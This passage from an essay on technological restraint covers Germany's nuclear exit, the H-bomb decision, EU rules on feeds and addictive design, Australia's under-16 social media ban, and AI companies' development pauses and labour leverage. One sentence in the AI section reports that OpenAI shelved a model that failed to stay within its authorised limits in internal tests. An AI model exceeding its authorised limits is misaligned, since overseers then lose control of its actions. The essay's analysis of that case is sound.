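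Germany relied far more on nuclear power, which supplied over a fifth of its electricity in 2010, and still gave it up. The government had just extended the reactors' lives, but it reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. The country burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and the state agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. Voters had kept the issue on the political agenda for decades, and the long timetable gave wind and solar power time to grow. The phase-out comes close to meeting the harder test that the ban on CFCs didn't meet, because Germany accepted real sacrifices. But the country changed how it made electricity rather than what people used electricity for.

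Attempts to hold back the hydrogen bomb failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and that October a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised the American government against an all-out effort to build the far more powerful weapon. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking other countries to renounce it too, and pointed out that outsiders could detect a test. President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950, reportedly after asking little more than whether the Russians could build one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have pressed on whatever the Americans did.

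Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Truman chose to walk through it, but rivalry had made it dangerous to hold back while someone else went ahead.

The opponents of the bomb were eminent and had access to the government, so lost leverage doesn't explain their failure very well. But they couldn't bind the Soviet Union. In the other three cases, the people who decided to stop could bind nearly everyone who might have carried on, or had little to fear from those they couldn't bind. For instance, other countries kept their reactors, but this gave them no power over Germany. The four cases suggest that dependence is easier to overcome than rivalry, at least when people have twenty years to do it, but they were chosen because they are clear, so they can't show how often restraint works.

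### A feed without profiling

Governments have recently tried to redirect online platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, or using data about a person to predict what will interest her. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes in detail a legal dispute over an attempt to enforce this rule.

Facebook and Instagram already had a feed that wasn't based on profiling, but users had trouble finding it. The apps also returned them to the profiled feed when they opened a new session or moved to another section. In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, which owns both apps. In October, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to remember each Dutch user's choice. The judges thought that making people choose repeatedly wore them out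 and infringed their autonomy.

Meta replied that such radical changes would take at least six to twelve months. It introduced them in early January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs. An appeals court upheld the order in March, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026), and Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

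The case is evidence that objectors have some leverage, since one campaign group in a fairly small country forced a change on a company with billions of users. It also suggests that companies may overstate how hard it is to change course. But the order covers only the Netherlands, although the same law applies throughout the EU.

Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* claims that the option gives users "unprecedented control" over their attention. That depends on how many use it, which Fabbri leaves open. In August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, was still seeking outside experts to help it find out how often people use such controls. People who switch may also keep following accounts that the old feed led them to follow.

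Official checks can miss these problems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) argues that the audits required by the DSA overlook how people experience the controls. Auditors from the accounting firm EY concluded that Facebook's option to change the feed was "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam court found that it wasn't, at least on Facebook's home page and in its section for short videos. The right to change the feed was meant to give people control, but the auditors reduced it to whether a button existed, a small example of a proxy replacing an end.

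### The price of shorter viewing

The Commission has also challenged features that keep people watching. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it made similar findings against Meta (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

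In November the European Commission turned to how TikTok ranks videos. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image are shown more and more of them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the "not interested" button may do too little because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests. One remedy it suggests is to stop using viewing time as a signal altogether. That would mean dropping the kind of measure that YouTube adopted in 2012 and relying more on people's stated wishes.

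So far the European Commission is only asking TikTok to change. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, counts three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, including one in July about protecting minors. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and also rejected the November ones (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025. Final decisions have been rare. When KPMG counted, 58 requests for information under the DSA had led to 15 investigations. The Commission had concluded three of them, two with binding commitments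 and one with a fine.

Internal documents from American lawsuits give some idea of why companies resist. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compare them with what TikTok and Meta told European regulators. TikTok's leaders allowed new tools for managing screen time on condition that they didn't reduce viewing by more than 5 per cent. The heaviest-using tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app, so for a teenager at that threshold the limit allowed a reduction of about

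242 × 0.05 ≈ 12 minutes

which would leave her watching for 3 hours and 50 minutes. One employee warned that even testing the tools might lose advertising revenue. Fewer than 2 per cent of minors used many of the two companies' safety features, and Meta had correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would ignore an optional reminder to take a break.

Most of this comes from the plaintiffs' filings, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full chance to answer. Many of the documents are also undated or several years old. If they are accurate, TikTok's managers could have reduced viewing further but had decided how much viewing they were willing to lose. They may have feared losing teenagers to Instagram. But the DSA binds Instagram too, and both companies are fighting its application to them, so it seems more likely that they want to protect revenue than that they want relief from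 competitive pressure. This isn't conclusive, because each may think the Commission has misjudged its app, and both would still have to compete with games and television.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia chose to keep children off social media platforms rather than change what the platforms optimise. Since 10 December 2025, services such as TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* reports that the platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days.

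That number overstates how effective the law was. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, is following more than 4,000 families for two years. Its first results cover the three months after the law took effect. The figure for any use of social media comes from Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*, and the others come from Insights.

| What eSafety measured | Before | After |
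|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media at all | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children using messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by a fifth, but the share using social media at all fell by only a twentieth. The true declines may be smaller, since some children may have hidden their use from the survey.

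A smaller study by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms three months into the law. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that many kept their own accounts, while others used fake ones or borrowed a friend's. Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. If use would also have risen in the younger groups without the law, the law may have had slightly more effect than the before-and-after comparison suggests.

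A rule like this can in principle free people from the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found, because everyone has to leave at once. But a 14-year-old who obeys the Australian law still has most of her friends online without her, so the law's failure is weak evidence about what would happen if they had all left. According to Khaama Press, about half of those who still had accounts reported no age check, so the companies had applied the rule very loosely.

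The rise in messaging suggests that children may have mainly wanted to talk to their friends, as Minitel users did. A group chat usually lets them do so without ranking what they see by how long it will hold their attention. But children also spent more time on games and on platforms the law didn't cover, and the survey doesn't show whether they were happier with the change.

Australia's Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws for its under-16 social media ban in September. The government defends the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, and many teenagers drink despite those limits. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports that the ban also faces a High Court challenge on the ground that it restricts political communication. Part of the ban's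 purpose was for children who never open an account to grow up with different habits, and three months of data can't show whether they will.

The law shows that voters could still get a parliament to act against some of the world's richest companies, but they had much less influence over whether those companies complied.

### Pauses at AI companies

Rivalry is easiest to see as an obstacle among the companies that build advanced AI. Their conduct up to early October 2026 supports both sides of the question.

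OpenAI stopped some of its work after accidents. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September and said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

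These decisions show that a leading company can sometimes stop. They also cost money, since a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release. But the training pause in August lasted only two weeks, and all the decisions followed incidents or failed tests that investigators could examine. A slow loss of human influence may never produce such an event.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators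 without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Anthropic's two positions resemble those of the students, who would not quit TikTok by themselves but wanted everyone to quit. This is fairly direct evidence for the first obstacle. The evidence would be stronger if asking for coordination were risky, but a company can safely ask for a joint slowdown that it doesn't expect to happen. Anthropic's response to a binding rule that reduced its own revenue would be better evidence.

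The US government could impose such a rule on the American companies, but President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Rivalry alone might explain why the companies carry on if nobody could bind them, but the government has considerable power to do so and has declined to use it. An American rule wouldn't cover Chinese companies, so the comparison with the hydrogen bomb has some force. A later president or Congress could still decide differently.

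### How far people have become dispensable

Workers and customers have leverage only while someone needs them. Several organisations measure how far AI is replacing people, but none of them measures this leverage.

More firms are using AI, but many still report no financial effect. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census Bureau survey figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The survey counts a firm that occasionally uses AI to draft a letter the same as one that has automated its accounts department. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37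 per cent. These figures are self-reported, and McKinsey, a consultancy, advises companies on AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they don't see a general collapse in employment. Such a gap can also open because other jobs are growing, and it doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. But if firms stop hiring beginners, they will have fewer experienced people later, much as with the translators Kulveit and colleagues describe.

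The AI company Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) independently tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering needed, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show whether agents can do this kind of research, and newer models may do better.

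Even an accurate figure for the share of work done by machines would be a poor measure of people's leverage. Suppose machines have taken over nine of a job's ten steps. If only a person can do the tenth, the work still stops when she walks out, and her bargaining position may even have improved. But a company that once had to satisfy 500 people may now have to satisfy only 50, and it can more easily pay them enough to stop objecting. Leverage could therefore pass to a small group whose interests differ from everyone else's long before it disappeared.

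OpenAI's staff showed how much leverage such a group can have. When the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had this leverage because the company couldn't build its models without them, though they used it to reinstate him rather than to slow AI development.

Researchers could test whether people are losing this power by tracking what strikes and resignations achieve as AI takes over more of an occupation. In 2023, when studios still needed them to write scripts, American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on the use of AI. If they struck again after studios had learned to produce most scripts without them, the terms they won would be better evidence about the fourth premise than a count of firms using AI.
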